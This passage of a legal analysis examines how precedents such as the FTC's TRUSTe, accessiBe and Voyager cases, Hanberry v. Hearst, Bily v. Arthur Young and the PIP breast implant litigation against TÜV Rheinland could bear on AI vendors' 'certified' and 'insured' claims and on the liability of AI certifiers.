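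The FTC also objected that TRUSTe let members keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. One commissioner dissented from that charge, arguing that TRUSTe itself hadn't given its members false information.

The case supports a rule that AI certifiers must carry out the checks they advertise. A certifier that promises quarterly tests and skips them may be deceiving buyers even if every certified agent works perfectly. A certifier with a lenient audit would not break the rule if it described the audit accurately.

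In January 2025 the FTC announced a $1 million settlement with accessiBe, which sold an AI tool for making websites usable by people with disabilities. The company had claimed the tool could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used technical standard. The FTC alleged that this was false and that accessiBe had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. The final order bars the company from making such compliance claims without evidence.

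An AI vendor that says its agent "complies with" a standard therefore needs evidence of how the product performs, not just a feature designed with the standard in mind. A certificate may provide that evidence, but only for what the auditor examined. The FTC's interest in these claims extends beyond household shoppers, since accessiBe's customers included businesses that bought the tool for their own websites.

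The FTC's Green Guides, its guidance on environmental marketing, deal with seals more directly. A company that displays a third party's seal still needs evidence for every claim that customers reasonably take from it. The guides also warn that a seal with no stated basis can suggest a much broader benefit than the certifier checked. The guides apply only to environmental claims, but a "Certified AI" badge raises the same problem. A badge that named the agent, the standard and the date would be safer for the vendor and more useful to the buyer.

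### When “insured” covers someone else's failure

Crypto companies provide the closest precedent for misleading claims about insurance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) protects deposits, usually up to $250,000 per customer, if an insured American bank fails. Voyager, a crypto platform, kept customers' dollars at such a bank and advertised that they were FDIC-insured, but the insurance didn't cover Voyager's own failure. In July 2022, after Voyager filed for bankruptcy, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve ordered it to stop suggesting otherwise.

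The following month, the FDIC sent similar demands to five other companies, including the American arm of the crypto exchange FTX. In 2023 Voyager settled an FTC case over its claims, accepting a permanent ban on handling consumers' assets and a $1.65 billion judgment. The FTC suspended the judgment so that Voyager's remaining money could go to its customers.

Voyager's customers could have checked that the bank account existed and that the bank was insured, and still have misunderstood what protection they had. A retailer could make the same mistake if its vendor advertises an "insured agent" under a policy that covers only the vendor. AI companies that describe a product as "insured" should state who is covered and for what.

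The precedent has limits because a specific federal law forbids companies from falsely implying that the FDIC insures their products, and no equivalent law covers private AI insurance. A regulator would have to rely on general rules against deception and show what customers understood the claim to mean. That may be harder when the customer is a procurement department that had a copy of the policy than when it is a member of the public who saw an advertisement.

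As of early December 2026, no American court or regulator appears to have decided a case specifically about an AI vendor's claim to be "certified" or "insured". The allegations against Delve could lead to such a decision, but they concern security reports rather than certificates for AI agents.

Buyers can write a vendor's claims into the contract without waiting for a regulator. A retailer, for example, can require the vendor to keep a certificate for the named agent and an insurance policy with a stated limit, and to report any lapse within a few days. If the vendor then loses its certificate, the retailer can rely on the contract without proving that an advertisement misled it.

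### Can customers sue the certifier?

In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeals court let a customer sue a company that had endorsed a product it neither made nor sold. Hanberry bought a pair of shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal, slipped on a vinyl floor and blamed the shoes. Hearst, the magazine's publisher, told readers it satisfied itself that the products advertised in its pages were good. Hanberry alleged that Hearst had not tested the shoes or had tested them carelessly.

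The trial court dismissed the claims against Hearst, but the appeals court revived the one for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a false statement made without reasonable grounds for believing it. Hearst had used its reputation for expertise to encourage sales and profited from doing so, so the court thought Hearst should take reasonable care before endorsing a product.

But the ruling only allowed the claim to proceed, without deciding whether Hearst had been careless. The court also refused to treat Hearst like a manufacturer, which can be liable for a defective product even if it took care. It reasoned that the seal implied, at most, that Hearst had examined samples and found the general design and materials satisfactory, not that every pair was free of defects.

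An AI certifier could make a similar argument if the vendor had replaced the agent's model since the audit. The argument would be much weaker if the certifier had never run the tests it advertised, or if the agent failed in the way those tests were meant to detect.

Hanberry was physically injured, and a retailer that only loses money would probably find it harder to sue. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors had relied on an accounting firm's audit of a computer company that later failed. California's Supreme Court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Others can sue for negligent misrepresentation only if the auditor intended to influence them, or a specific group to which they belong. A retailer named as a recipient of an AI audit report would have a better case than one that only saw a badge on a website.

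The litigation over PIP breast implants shows how long it can take to hold a certifier responsible. PIP, a French manufacturer, secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received them. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality management system, as European law required before the implants could be sold. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. According to the facts before the European Court of Justice, it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

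Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that a certifier in this position had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason to suspect PIP.

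This rule gives certifiers an incentive to look at fewer records, because doing so makes them less likely to find evidence that would oblige them to investigate. If a similar rule applied to AI, a certifier that never searched an agent's logs could be in a better legal position than one that searched them and missed a warning.

Other courts were more willing to hold TÜV Rheinland responsible. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the German Federal Court accepted that a certifier of medical devices could in principle owe compensation to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeals court overturned the decision in 2015, and the country's highest civil court reopened the case in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

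Many patients had turned to the certifier because PIP had gone bankrupt. PIP had liability insurance, but the policy covered only women who had their operations in France. A patient in Germany challenged that restriction, but the European Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that EU law against nationality discrimination didn't forbid it. PIP could therefore have truthfully called itself both certified and insured, even though this patient would have had no claim on the policy.

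Courts might treat AI certifiers differently, since TÜV Rheinland had a specific legal role in approving medical devices, while AIUC's scheme is voluntary. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the government's rules couldn't be guilty of it.

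Few organisations might accept the work without some protection, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But an IVO that was merely careless would owe the victims nothing, so its main risk would be losing its licence.
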